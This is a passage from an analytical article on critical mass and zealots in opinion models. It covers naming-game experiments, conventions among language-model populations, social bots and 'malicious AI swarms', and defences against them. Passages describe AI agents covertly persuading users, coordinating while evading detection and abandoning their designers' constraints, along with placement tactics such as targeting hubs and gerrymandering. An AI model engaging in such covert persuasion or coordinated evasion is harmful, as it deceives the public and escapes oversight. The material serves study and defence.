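The critical mass is 9.79%. In a voter model with equally good options, 5% zealots would eventually convert everyone, but here they convert fewer than 1% of agents. As in the q-voter model, the average time a finite group takes to switch to B grows exponentially with group size when the share of zealots is below the critical mass, and logarithmically when it is above.

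The 10% figure is specific to this rule. If only the listener updates its list, the critical mass falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for groups whose members differ in how committed they are. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim varied two other parameters of the rule in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014) and still found a critical mass.

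A very small committed minority can also be enough. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) simulated a naming game on recorded face-to-face contacts in a French high school, where up to five people could talk at once. In one run, a single zealot among 327 people (0.3%) overturned the convention. Groups in that run often failed to agree on a word even when they could have, which made the old convention easier to dislodge.

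### An experiment with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants saw only their partner's answer and didn't know their partner's identity or the size of the group.

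Every group soon agreed on a name. Confederates working for the researchers then all began entering the same new name and continued until the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other participants used the new name in the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. One of these groups had only one more confederate than a group where the new name failed to spread.

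Voter-model copying doesn't fit these results. With 21% zealots and an average trial of 45 rounds, it would have left fewer than 1% of the others using the old name. People in this task evidently needed more than one contrary example to switch.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold near 25% from a model in which each agent uses the word it has heard most often in its last 12 interactions. They had estimated this memory length from earlier experiments, and the rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. In simulations of 1,000 agents, the threshold was 24.2%. Wyse and Foxall's formula, from the previous section, gives the same value for a memory of 12. The threshold rises with memory length, reaching about 40% for a memory of 100 interactions.

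*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) also considers conventions of unequal value. Agents weight each word's frequency in memory by the payoff for matching on it. If the new convention is worth twice as much as the old one, zealots can establish it with less than 10% of the population. Adapting Wyse and Foxall's formula to these payoffs gives 9.8%. If the established convention is instead worth twice as much, the same formula gives about 43%. Centola and colleagues write that a bias towards the established convention requires only marginally larger groups of zealots, but this can be true only if the bias is much weaker than in this example.

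Ten groups are too few to estimate a threshold precisely, and Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be universal. Later experiments have used other tasks. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) credit Andreoni and colleagues with showing in 2021 that measurable features of a group predict its tipping point. Ehret and colleagues reported in 2022 that group identities can undermine tipping after an intervention. Neither result confirms or refutes the 25% figure for naming.

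Shymanski and colleagues' own simulations suggest that a threshold may also depend on zealots staying in place. Their ordinary agents follow the majority of their neighbours, a rule under which scattered zealots had no influence in the network simulations described earlier. But these zealots can swap places with neighbours, and in most settings they eventually converted everyone, so the main question was how long that took.

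### Groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a similar game. At each turn, a model received a written description of the rules and of its last few interactions, usually five, and chose one of two letters. It gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The description didn't mention that the player belonged to a group.

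With no history, the models chose the two letters about equally often, but groups of 24 settled on one letter more often than the other because of how the models responded to their histories. After failing to match twice, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q chose M next with a probability of 85%, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q with a probability of only 45%. Asymmetries like this add up as agents interact. Ashery and colleagues call the convention that wins more often "strong" and the other "weak".

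They then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added zealots for the other. The strong convention took more zealots to overturn than the weak one. Critical masses ranged from 2% (one of 48 agents running Llama 3) to 67% (16 of 24 agents running Llama 2). Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weak convention without any zealots. These figures come from small groups, where one agent accounts for 2 to 4 percentage points, and for most models the zealots had only 30 rounds to succeed.

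Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing training data about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most of the models identified the game as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many also predicted that the group would converge. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues point out that the strength and direction of the collective bias differ between models. Familiarity with the game could explain why groups agree, but not why one arbitrary letter is harder to dislodge than another. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to use language models as stand-ins for people.

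Running a model for every choice is too slow for large groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) therefore gave four models every possible history and recorded the probability of each word. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 histories, including the shorter ones at the start of a game. Each model's table of probabilities, called a policy, can replace the model in simulations, and these simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

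The strong word won more reliably in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes and every run at the largest. In the weighted voter model, a small advantage likewise becomes decisive in a large group. But a word's strength in a group can't be inferred from individual preferences. A lone Llama 3.1 agent favours "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

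### Zealots on hubs, at random and on the edge of the network

In all these studies of language models, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) put the same policies on networks of 10,000 agents. The policies come from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models. Each population used a single model and one of eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he".

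At each step, the simulation picks a random link, and the two linked agents each say a word and remember the result. Zealots always say the same word, and all other agents start with memories full of agreements on the other word. The critical mass is the smallest share of zealots that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

Two of the networks have power-law degree distributions with a minimum degree of 4. In the heterogeneous one (γ = 2.5), the average degree is 8.6 and the biggest hubs have up to 100 links. In the nearly homogeneous one (γ = 5), the average is 4.8 and large hubs are very rare. Zealots occupied the agents with the most links, the agents with the fewest, or random positions. The last column of the table doesn't come from Passaro and colleagues, but can be calculated from the degree distributions:

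| Network | Zealots' position | Median critical mass | Their share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2.5 | most links | 2.6% | 16% |
| γ = 2.5 | random | 16.0% | 16% |
| γ = 2.5 | fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| γ = 5 | most links | 6.4% | 13% |
| γ = 5 | random | 12.8% | 13% |
| γ = 5 | fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

On the heterogeneous network, 260 well-connected zealots had the same effect as 1,600 randomly chosen ones or about 3,500 with few links. In each network, the three groups held almost the same share of edges, as expected from the section on hubs.

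The result supports edge share as a measure of influence but not the voter model's copying rule, because edge share determines how often agents hear from zealots, regardless of how they respond. The result also rests on medians across all the models, word pairs and directions of change, and individual cases can differ. For one direction of QwQ's "wife" and "husband", the critical mass on the heterogeneous network was 7% when zealots were on hubs, 22% when they were placed at random and 39% when they were on agents with few links. These correspond to roughly 29%, 22% and 19% of the link ends, so hubs still required the fewest zealots, but zealots there had less influence than their edge share suggests.

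Hubs never needed more zealots than random positions, which never needed more than positions with few links. In some cases, though, position hardly mattered:

- With Llama 3.1, agreement on "her" (against "his") or "short" (against "tall") collapsed without any zealots.
- In six of the nine other Llama pairs, between 1 and 32 zealots were enough to overturn the weak convention, too few for the search method to separate the three positions reliably.
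- With QwQ, one convention in each of three word pairs gave way only when nearly everyone was a zealot. Even on the hubs of the heterogeneous network, it took 97.7%.

### Installing the less preferred convention

Strong and weak conventions are a rough counterpart to options of unequal quality. A match pays the same on either word, but the group tends towards one of them. Installing the weak convention means overturning the strong one, and when everyone was linked to everyone, this took more zealots than the reverse in 34 of 44 cases, with four ties. With randomly placed zealots, the median critical masses were:

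| Model | Convention installed | Everyone linked | γ = 2.5 | γ = 5 | Four links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | weak | 23.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | strong | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | weak | 16.6% | 15.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | strong | 10.2% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| QwQ | weak | 43.5% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| QwQ | strong | 23.0% | 14.1% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
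| Phi-4 | weak | 28.8% | 21.1% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | strong | 26.2% | 18.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

(Passaro and colleagues label each row by the convention being overturned, so their "strong" rows appear here as "weak".)

The weighted voter model correctly predicts that a weaker option needs more zealots. It also predicts that the better option needs no critical mass. Results with Llama come close to this second prediction, but in fully linked groups the strong convention needed 10% zealots with GPT-4o and 26% with Phi-4. An established convention resists being overturned, whether or not it is the preferred one. The threshold responses described in the previous section produce this kind of resistance, but single-neighbour copying doesn't.

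The voter model also predicts a lower threshold when agents have few neighbours. With four neighbours each, the threshold for zealots backing the weaker option should be about a quarter lower than in a fully linked group. GPT-4o's threshold for installing the weak convention fell by about that much, but Phi-4's fell by more than half, QwQ's barely changed and Llama's rose.

The preferred convention sometimes depended on the network. Without zealots, groups of 100,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" when every agent was linked to every other, and always on "he" when each agent had four links. In the voter model, an option has the same quality on every network, so a single value of Q can't represent a convention's strength.

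Several other voter-model results remain untested here. All the zealots in a run back the same convention, so the simulations don't show what the average opinion is when both sides have zealots, or how much it fluctuates. Links run both ways and both partners speak, so the differences between copying a neighbour's opinion and imposing an opinion on a neighbour don't arise either.

### Going through a third convention

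A convention that withstands a direct challenge may still be overturned in two steps. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight words for emotions, again using policies from four language models and linking everyone to everyone. The critical mass for a pair often depended on the direction of the change. In populations running a DeepSeek model, 3% zealots could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Some changes happened without any zealots, and others were impossible with any number of them.

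If moving a group directly from A to B takes too many zealots, the zealots can first move it to C and then from C to B. Tunstall's zealots, described earlier, did this in the voter model by lowering quality one step at a time. In that model, going through an option of intermediate quality always reduces the largest number of zealots needed at any one time, but the numbers needed for the separate steps always add up to more than the direct route takes. In the language-model populations, some detours reduced even the total, and some established a convention that no direct challenge could. Such detours were rare, and fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word lowered the total.

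Adding the third word to the available choices could make the direct change easier, even if the group did not adopt that word first. Depending on the model, this helped with 15% to 40% of changes, while using two separate steps helped with 12% to 23%.

Zealots can also promote the third word briefly and then switch to their real target. In one population running a Qwen model, this worked with 14% zealots, while a direct challenge required 17%. If the zealots switched too early, the group stayed with the old word, and if they switched too late, it settled on the third word. Fewer than one in five changes had any moment at which switching worked.

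## Social bots as zealots

A social bot is an automated account that takes part in online discussion as if it were a person. Nobody can talk it out of its opinion, but people can read its posts and repeat them, so it looks like a zealot. If the comparison holds, a few well-placed bots could do what 16 hub zealots did in the simulations and lead a whole network to the weaker option. Getting from the model to a real platform takes five premises:

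1. Bots keep to one opinion.
2. People copy the opinions they see.
3. Bots reach positions from which many people see them.
4. An option's quality is a fixed rate at which people pass it on.
5. The network stays as it is, and zealots have enough time to take effect.

### Fixed opinions, changing arguments

Bots that follow a script fit the definition of a zealot well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes older coordinated campaigns as dependent on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. In the best-documented campaign, before the 2016 US election, employees of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. These were not social bots in the strict sense, but in the model an account that never changes sides is a zealot whether a script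 or a paid employee runs it.

Such campaigns may not push a single opinion. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) note in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that researchers and government investigators believe the Russian campaign aimed both to win votes for Donald Trump and to deepen polarisation. A campaign that aims to deepen polarisation can support both sides at once, which in the voter model prevents agreement without shifting an even split.

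Bots that use language models can vary their arguments while holding a fixed opinion. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such an agent is still a zealot because its goal is fixed, but it can look for the wording that persuades each reader. In the voter model, this ability corresponds to a larger weight, like that of the louder zealots in an earlier section.

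It may also be a less dependable zealot than a script. Schroeder and colleagues warn that large swarms could develop their own norms and abandon their designers' constraints, through the kind of tipping seen in groups of language models. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) met a milder problem in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They instructed chatbots to work arguments for or against a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) into everyday conversations, and those assigned to argue against it often began by acknowledging its benefits.

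A bot doesn't need to be perfectly consistent, though. Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, model bots that express opinion A with a fixed probability η and B otherwise. People also express A or B at each step. Their probability of expressing A has a constant part c, which acts as a leaning of their own, and a part that rises with the number of recent A opinions they remember. If r is the total weight of those memories, a network without bots settles at

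p* = c/(1 − r).

With a bot that takes up a share α of everyone's attention, it settles at

p = ((1 − α)·c + α·η) / (1 − (1 − α)·r).

For example, c = 0.2 and r = 0.5 give a bot-free level of 40%. A bot with a tenth of everyone's attention raises this to 51% if it always expresses A and to 42% if it expresses A half the time, but lowers it to 38% if it expresses A 30% of the time. Singh and colleagues prove that on any connected network, a single bot raises everyone's probability of expressing A exactly when η is above p*. So a bot that posts a balanced mix of opinions can still raise the level of A if the audience leans against it.

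In the paper's model, forgetting and delays affect how quickly the network settles, but the final level depends only on how many opinions people remember and how much weight they give them, not on how old those opinions are.

### What people do with the opinions they see

The same formula shows how much the bot's effect depends on people having no leaning of their own. Suppose the bot-free level stays at 40% and the bot always expresses A and gets a tenth of everyone's attention. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises the final level from 51% to 72%, and r = 0.99 raises it to 95%. The voter model is the limiting case, where r = 1, people have no leaning, and the bot wins over everyone.

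The opinion surveys and election results described earlier are consistent with too many models to show whether people copy each other's opinions. A better test tracks what people saw and whether they then changed their minds. Eady and colleagues compared the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 with their answers just before the election and their reported votes. They then linked these responses to the posts in each person's timeline. They found no meaningful relationship between the number of posts from Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The estimated effect on the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

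The voter model predicts very little effect at this level of exposure, so the result does not refute copying. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Suppose people copy these posts at random, and the news media and politicians are evenly split and never change their minds. By the ratio formula, the Russian posts would raise their side's average from 50% to 74.5/145, or 51.4%.

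Even that estimate is too high, because 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure. If exposure was also that concentrated in the last month, the heavily exposed 1% would shift a lot and everyone else by less than half a point. The average shift would be about 0.75 points before anyone copied those who had shifted, which is just inside the interval that Eady and colleagues report. The people who saw most of the posts also had little room to shift further, since those who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did.

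The study is therefore strong evidence that this campaign had little effect on individual Twitter users, but only weak evidence about how people respond to zealots in general. It is also observational and doesn't cover other platforms or the hacking that accompanied the campaign.

Experiments can control the exposure. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had used the platform normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group used an unmodified assistant. Another used an assistant that covertly argued against the user's position on basic income whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The third used the unmodified assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

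That single conversation shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On an index of three questions, the shift was 0.36 standard deviations for the conversation and 0.034 for the covert persuasion, which was only just distinguishable from zero.

A passing remark evidently persuades far less than a sustained argument, and exposure explains only part of the gap. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people with the covert assistant, but if the other 60% produced the whole effect, they still moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

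In the voter model, by contrast, an agent always adopts the opinion it picks. Lowering the chance of copying equally for every source would only slow the model down. The final outcome changes if people discount bots more than they discount friends, which the experiment doesn't measure. Each participant also talked in private with only one assistant, whereas Schroeder and colleagues are mainly worried about many accounts that appear to be independent people who agree. They argue that people revise their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than in response to evidence.

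Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, used a voting game with 2,520 people to study how people respond to apparent peers. Each game had two parties of 12 players. For four minutes, players could change their voting intention while watching a poll of a few others. If a party ended with more than 60% of the vote, its members earned four times as much as the losing side. If neither party did, nobody earned anything. Players therefore wanted their own party to win but preferred losing to deadlock.

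In one version, six of the 24 players were bots that always voted for the same party and were placed to sway as many polls as possible. That party averaged 53% of the vote, with a maximum of 63%. The shift was statistically significant, but the party did not win significantly more games. If every human player had copied others as in the voter model, the bots would eventually have converted them all. Four minutes may have been too short for that, but the players also had a financial reason to resist. The behaviour that Stewart and colleagues inferred from the games suggests that some of the people were zealots too.

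Bots could also change what a group appears to think without changing anyone's mind. In spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes their view look rarer and silences others who share it. In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) built an agent-based model of this process on a network. The most central agent determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time. In a highly polarised setting, bots that made up 2–4% of the network could shift the climate of opinion towards their view in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the density of the network.

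If the two sides start out equal, the bots' side would win about half the time without the bots, so winning two times out of three means the bots change the result in roughly one case in six. That is a large effect for so few accounts. The effect is on what people say in public, though, so a secret ballot might come out differently.

### Who reads the bots

The copying rule that best fits a platform depends on who starts the contact. Someone with limited time who scrolls through a feed chooses among the accounts they follow, like the listener in the voter model. An account that replies to people or messages them one at a time is closer to the speaker in the invasion process, where a well-connected position gives a zealot no advantage. If people read every post in their feeds, those who followed more accounts would update more often, as in link dynamics. Few people read everything, so the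 voter model probably fits public feeds best of the three.

On a platform with one-way links, a zealot's influence comes from its followers, and the number of accounts it follows or contacts is irrelevant. If a bot follows 10,000 accounts but has only 50 followers, each of whom follows 500 equally active accounts, it directly receives 50/500, or a tenth, of one person's attention. A newspaper with 100,000 such followers receives the equivalent of 200 people's full attention.

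Totals for the Russian campaign can be misleading because exposure was concentrated among a few users and a few accounts. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American Twitter users may have had at least one of the campaign's posts in their timelines in the eight months before the election. Yet in any given week of the last month, at least half of their respondents had none. Over the whole period, a tenth of the respondents accounted for 98% of the exposure, and 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the campaign's content that appeared in timelines. A few accounts became something like hubs, at least for a narrow audience, but the great majority reached hardly anyone.

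Only a small part of this exposure came from people following the Russian accounts directly. By election day, 75–80% came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts. The campaign therefore depended on real people to spread its posts. In the voter model, these people correspond to the converts through whom a zealot reaches the rest of the network.

*The strength of weak bots* tries to explain why content from bots tends to spread quickly even though bots have very limited contact with human users. In its agent-based model, limited contact can be an advantage. A plausible reason is that someone a bot has only partly persuaded remains close enough to their friends to influence them, whereas a complete convert may lose that influence.

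Hubs may not be the best targets for bots. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) models people who prefer high-quality posts but have limited attention. In the model, bots lowered the overall quality of information more when they targeted random users than when they targeted hubs. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about hub zealots, because a bot that a hub follows is not a hub. Its posts compete with everything else the hub reads, and earlier calculations showed that a weak outside source gains little from targeting well-connected people.

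The result changes if people listen only to the hub. Singh and colleagues compare a bot that influences only the hub of such a network with one that influences every member directly. In the earlier example, with a bot-free level of 40% and a bot that always expresses A, the other members rise to 45% if the bot reaches only the hub and to 51% if it reaches everyone. Reaching the hub alone therefore has half the effect of reaching the whole network. This fraction equals r, the weight of remembered opinions, because the bot's influence is multiplied by r when it passes through the hub.

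Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI agents could work at the edge of a network, where mobilisation often begins, rather than at its centre. Language models could also help these agents map communities, find receptive ones and win followers there. People at the edge have fewer sources, so each bot accounts for a larger share of what they hear, but a movement that begins there still has to spread.

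Position can matter even when every account has the same number of readers. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A party wastes influence on members who already see a large majority for it, and gains most where a little influence turns a minority in someone's poll into a majority. Let Δ be the share of a player's sources who belong to the player's own party. The player's influence assortment is

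Δ if Δ is at least ½, and −(1 − Δ) otherwise.

If a player sees six others, increasing the number who belong to their own party from two to four raises this score from −0.67 to +0.67. Increasing it from four to six adds only 0.33. The party with the higher average score should therefore have an advantage.

In games without bots, where both parties had equal numbers and every player had equal reach, the favoured party averaged 57% of the vote and reached 67% at most. In simulations of larger networks with hubs, the right arrangement of links let a party win a majority against one twice its size. Stewart and colleagues found comparable imbalances in online political discussions before US elections. These results depend on people following the majority they see. When people instead copy a single neighbour, a third neighbour supporting one side adds exactly as much influence as the first.

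Networks with hubs make such distortions easier. A majority illusion occurs when most of a person's contacts hold an opinion that is a minority view in the whole network. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* describes simulations in which networks were most susceptible to this illusion when well-connected members tended to link to poorly connected ones. A bot at such a hub would be one of the few contacts of many people.

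Ranking algorithms could give bots a large audience even if they have few followers. Classic campaigns inflate the activity around a post so that the platform shows it to more people, and swarms could do this with likes from accounts that don't look coordinated. But Schroeder and colleagues also write that if AI-written posts flood people's feeds, algorithms and users may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. New bots would then have more trouble becoming hubs, and an endorsement by an established account would have more influence.

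### What quality means online

Online, the closest counterpart to option quality is how readily people repeat a claim. Accuracy may affect this, but so do anger, fear and loyalty to a group. Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms often reward content that triggers such reactions more than careful or civil messages. A false claim can therefore be the "better" option A and win without zealots. The threshold for a weaker option applies only if the bots' message spreads less readily than its rival.

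A swarm could also raise the rate by trying out many versions of a message, measuring the response and spreading the most successful ones. In the weighted voter model, improving B from Q = 0.9 to 0.95 halves the share of link ends that zealots need to eliminate A, from 10% to 5%. Once Q passes 1, B becomes the stronger option and the threshold disappears.

The basic-income experiment suggests that a single number may not describe an option's quality. Under covert persuasion, opponents who heard arguments for basic income moved by 0.057 standard deviations, while supporters who heard arguments against it moved by 0.022. In open conversations, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. One likely reason for the difference is that arguments in favour were easier to fit into a conversation about something else, and they came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per person,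 compared with 1.8 for arguments against. The comparison was not part of the original plan, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but quality here depends on the channel, which a campaign can choose, as well as on the option.

If people can read only a few posts, a flood of poor ones can crowd out good ones they would rather share. Lou and colleagues found that the success of bots depended more on reaching a critical fraction of the network than on making their posts attention-grabbing. This suggests that a bot campaign doesn't need an appealing message if enough people follow its accounts. The weighted voter model has a similar trade-off between the quality gap and the zealots' share, but it doesn't limit how many posts can circulate.

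### Moving networks and limited time

All the long-run results assume that the process has enough time to reach them. If people reconsider an issue once a week, the two options are equally good, and bots on one side account for 1% of what people copy, opposing support halves every 69 weeks. Over an eight-month election campaign, it would fall by less than a third, and the bots would need to be active the whole time. If people reconsidered the issue every day, the same bots could halve opposing support in ten weeks. Converting the model's steps into calendar time therefore requires knowing how often people change their minds.

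People can unfollow accounts they disagree with. Klamser and Wiedermann simulated this with 800 agents, who had an average of four links each and began with many different opinions. At each step, a random agent picked a neighbour. With probability φ, the agent cut that link and connected to a random agent who shared its opinion. Otherwise, the agent copied the neighbour's opinion, unless the agent was a zealot. Zealots made up 1% of the agents and all shared one opinion.

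At φ = 0.04, the zealots' opinion reached an average of 98% of the network. When φ passed about 0.45, the network broke up into groups of like-minded agents, and the zealots could no longer reach most of their audience. Giving each zealot 20 extra links increased their reach fivefold near that threshold, but did not quite double it when agents rewired at almost every step (φ = 0.96).

Zealots did much better when they rewired only to agents who disagreed with them. The network then stayed connected up to φ = 0.77, because the zealots kept linking to groups that would otherwise have been cut off. Bots can also seek out opponents, but in this model a new link carries influence both ways, whereas on most platforms following someone doesn't make that person read your posts. The result applies to bots only if opponents follow them back or the platform shows opponents the bots' replies.

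Cheung, Liu and Szeto (2021), in *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model*, studied equal camps of zealots in a network that changes even faster. Whenever an agent updates, it drops all its links and makes new ones, connecting to each agent who agrees with it with probability q and to each who disagrees with probability 1 − q. If q is above one half, one opinion can dominate for a long time, provided the zealots on each side make up less than

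1/2 − 1/(4q)

of the population. For q = 0.7 the limit is 14.3%. With 10% zealots on each side, the equations give one opinion a stable 77% of the population, even though the long-run average is still 50%. The time it takes to reach that average grows exponentially with population size. Cheung and colleagues conclude that in real, large populations the temporary majority matters more than the equilibrium.

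A preference for like-minded contacts therefore protects an existing majority, much as cross-inhibition does. A campaign that starts before opinions have settled could influence which side becomes the majority, but the same campaign might achieve almost nothing once a majority has formed.

### A cheap lever or mostly unseen

Bots are arguably a cheap way to influence opinion. One operator could run thousands of AI personas around the clock, and ordinary users spread much of the Russian campaign's content for free. The spiral-of-silence model, the voting game and the open chatbot conversations all suggest that bots influence people once they are in contact with them.

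However, there is evidence that such contact is rare. People in the chatbot experiment had to have at least ten conversations a week to be paid, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it can be raised in so many conversations. Even so, only a third of those with the covert assistant had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. They estimate that without these changes it would have taken 11 more weeks to reach as many people.

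The measured evidence so far favours the second view. The disagreement is mostly about how many people bots reach, not whether a bot can persuade people once it has their attention. Schroeder and colleagues base their case for larger effects on what AI agents can do and how platforms reward coordinated messages, and they present many of the harms as conditional. They too report no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from the Russian campaign, the past campaign they discuss in detail.

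This doesn't cover cases where the party running the bots also controls what people see. A company that owns a chatbot or a feed doesn't have to wait for a natural opening, as the changes to the digest and home page illustrate. Velez and colleagues argue that such a company would have to act openly to persuade people meaningfully, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash. This seems right for a single assistant that keeps returning to one policy, but it is less reassuring about a ranking algorithm, because any one user would find it much harder to notice how the algorithm selects content.

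### Removing bots, limiting their reach and strengthening accurate voices

The effect of removing some of the bots depends on the copying rule. In the weighted voter model, if a weaker option has survived only because of zealots, removing half of them halves its support. With Q = 0.9, removing 25 of 50 zealots in a group of 1,000 reduces the weaker option's average from 500 supporters to 250. But if the options are equally good and all the bots are on one side, partial removal only delays the bots' win, because even a few remaining bots eventually prevail. Under threshold rules and cross-inhibition, removal works best early, because once the group has switched, it can stay on the bots' option even after all the bots are gone.

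The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of success. In the Russian campaign, the most visible 1% of accounts produced 89% of the content, so deleting all the others would have removed only 11%. Removing bots also doesn't change back the people they have already converted. If bots have only silenced people, as in the model of Ross and colleagues, the silent majority still holds its view and may need only a sign that others share it, such as a representative poll, to speak up.

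In most of these models, bots' influence depends on their share of what people read, and limiting their reach lowers that share. Showing all suspected bots' posts half as often lowers it about as much as removing half of the bots, if they are equally visible. A platform can limit an account's reach when it is fairly sure but not certain that the account is automated. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous detection of unusual coordination, with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that let users label, down-rank or hide suspicious posts. Detection would focus on whether accounts are authentic and independent, so nobody would have to judge whether a post is true.

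Schroeder and colleagues expect an arms race, since swarms can learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements. Real movements also coordinate and can look suspicious, so detection mistakes would silence people. Platforms may have little incentive to search thoroughly for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertising. They therefore suggest commercial penalties, such as excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that governments could abuse such rules.

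In the voting game, bots were effective because of where they were placed, so a platform could also limit their reach by showing people a more representative sample of opinion. This would help against information gerrymandering even if the platform couldn't tell which accounts were bots. Klamser and Wiedermann similarly advise people to keep links to other groups, which in their model protects someone whose own group has fallen under the zealots' influence. But zealots who make up 1% of a well-connected network can take it over completely, so the advice works best if the other groups have few zealots.

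Fighting bots with opposing bots is the riskiest way to strengthen accurate voices. Singh and colleagues show that several bots cancel out only if, for every person, each bot's share of that person's attention multiplied by its (η − p*) adds up to zero across the bots. Suppose a campaign bot always expresses A and has 10% of everyone's attention, in a population where support for A would otherwise be 40%. A counter-bot that almost never expresses A would need about 15% of the same people's attention. If it reached a different audience, some people would end up above their original level and others below it.

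Even if opposing bots cancel each other perfectly, they restore only the average. When both parties in the voting game had bots, neither gained an advantage, and every game ended in deadlock. Schroeder and colleagues also object that defenders who refuse to deceive people or exploit their anger will be at a disadvantage against opponents who do both.

Human advocates who identify themselves avoid the deception. Even a few can keep the better option from dying out, though large numbers of them can also prevent agreement. Making accurate information easier to share can help. If the rival claim spreads 80% as readily as the accurate one instead of 90%, bots need twice the share of attention to eliminate the accurate claim. This works only if the accurate claim already spreads more readily. If it doesn't, that gap has to be closed first, because the false claim can win even after every bot has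 gone.
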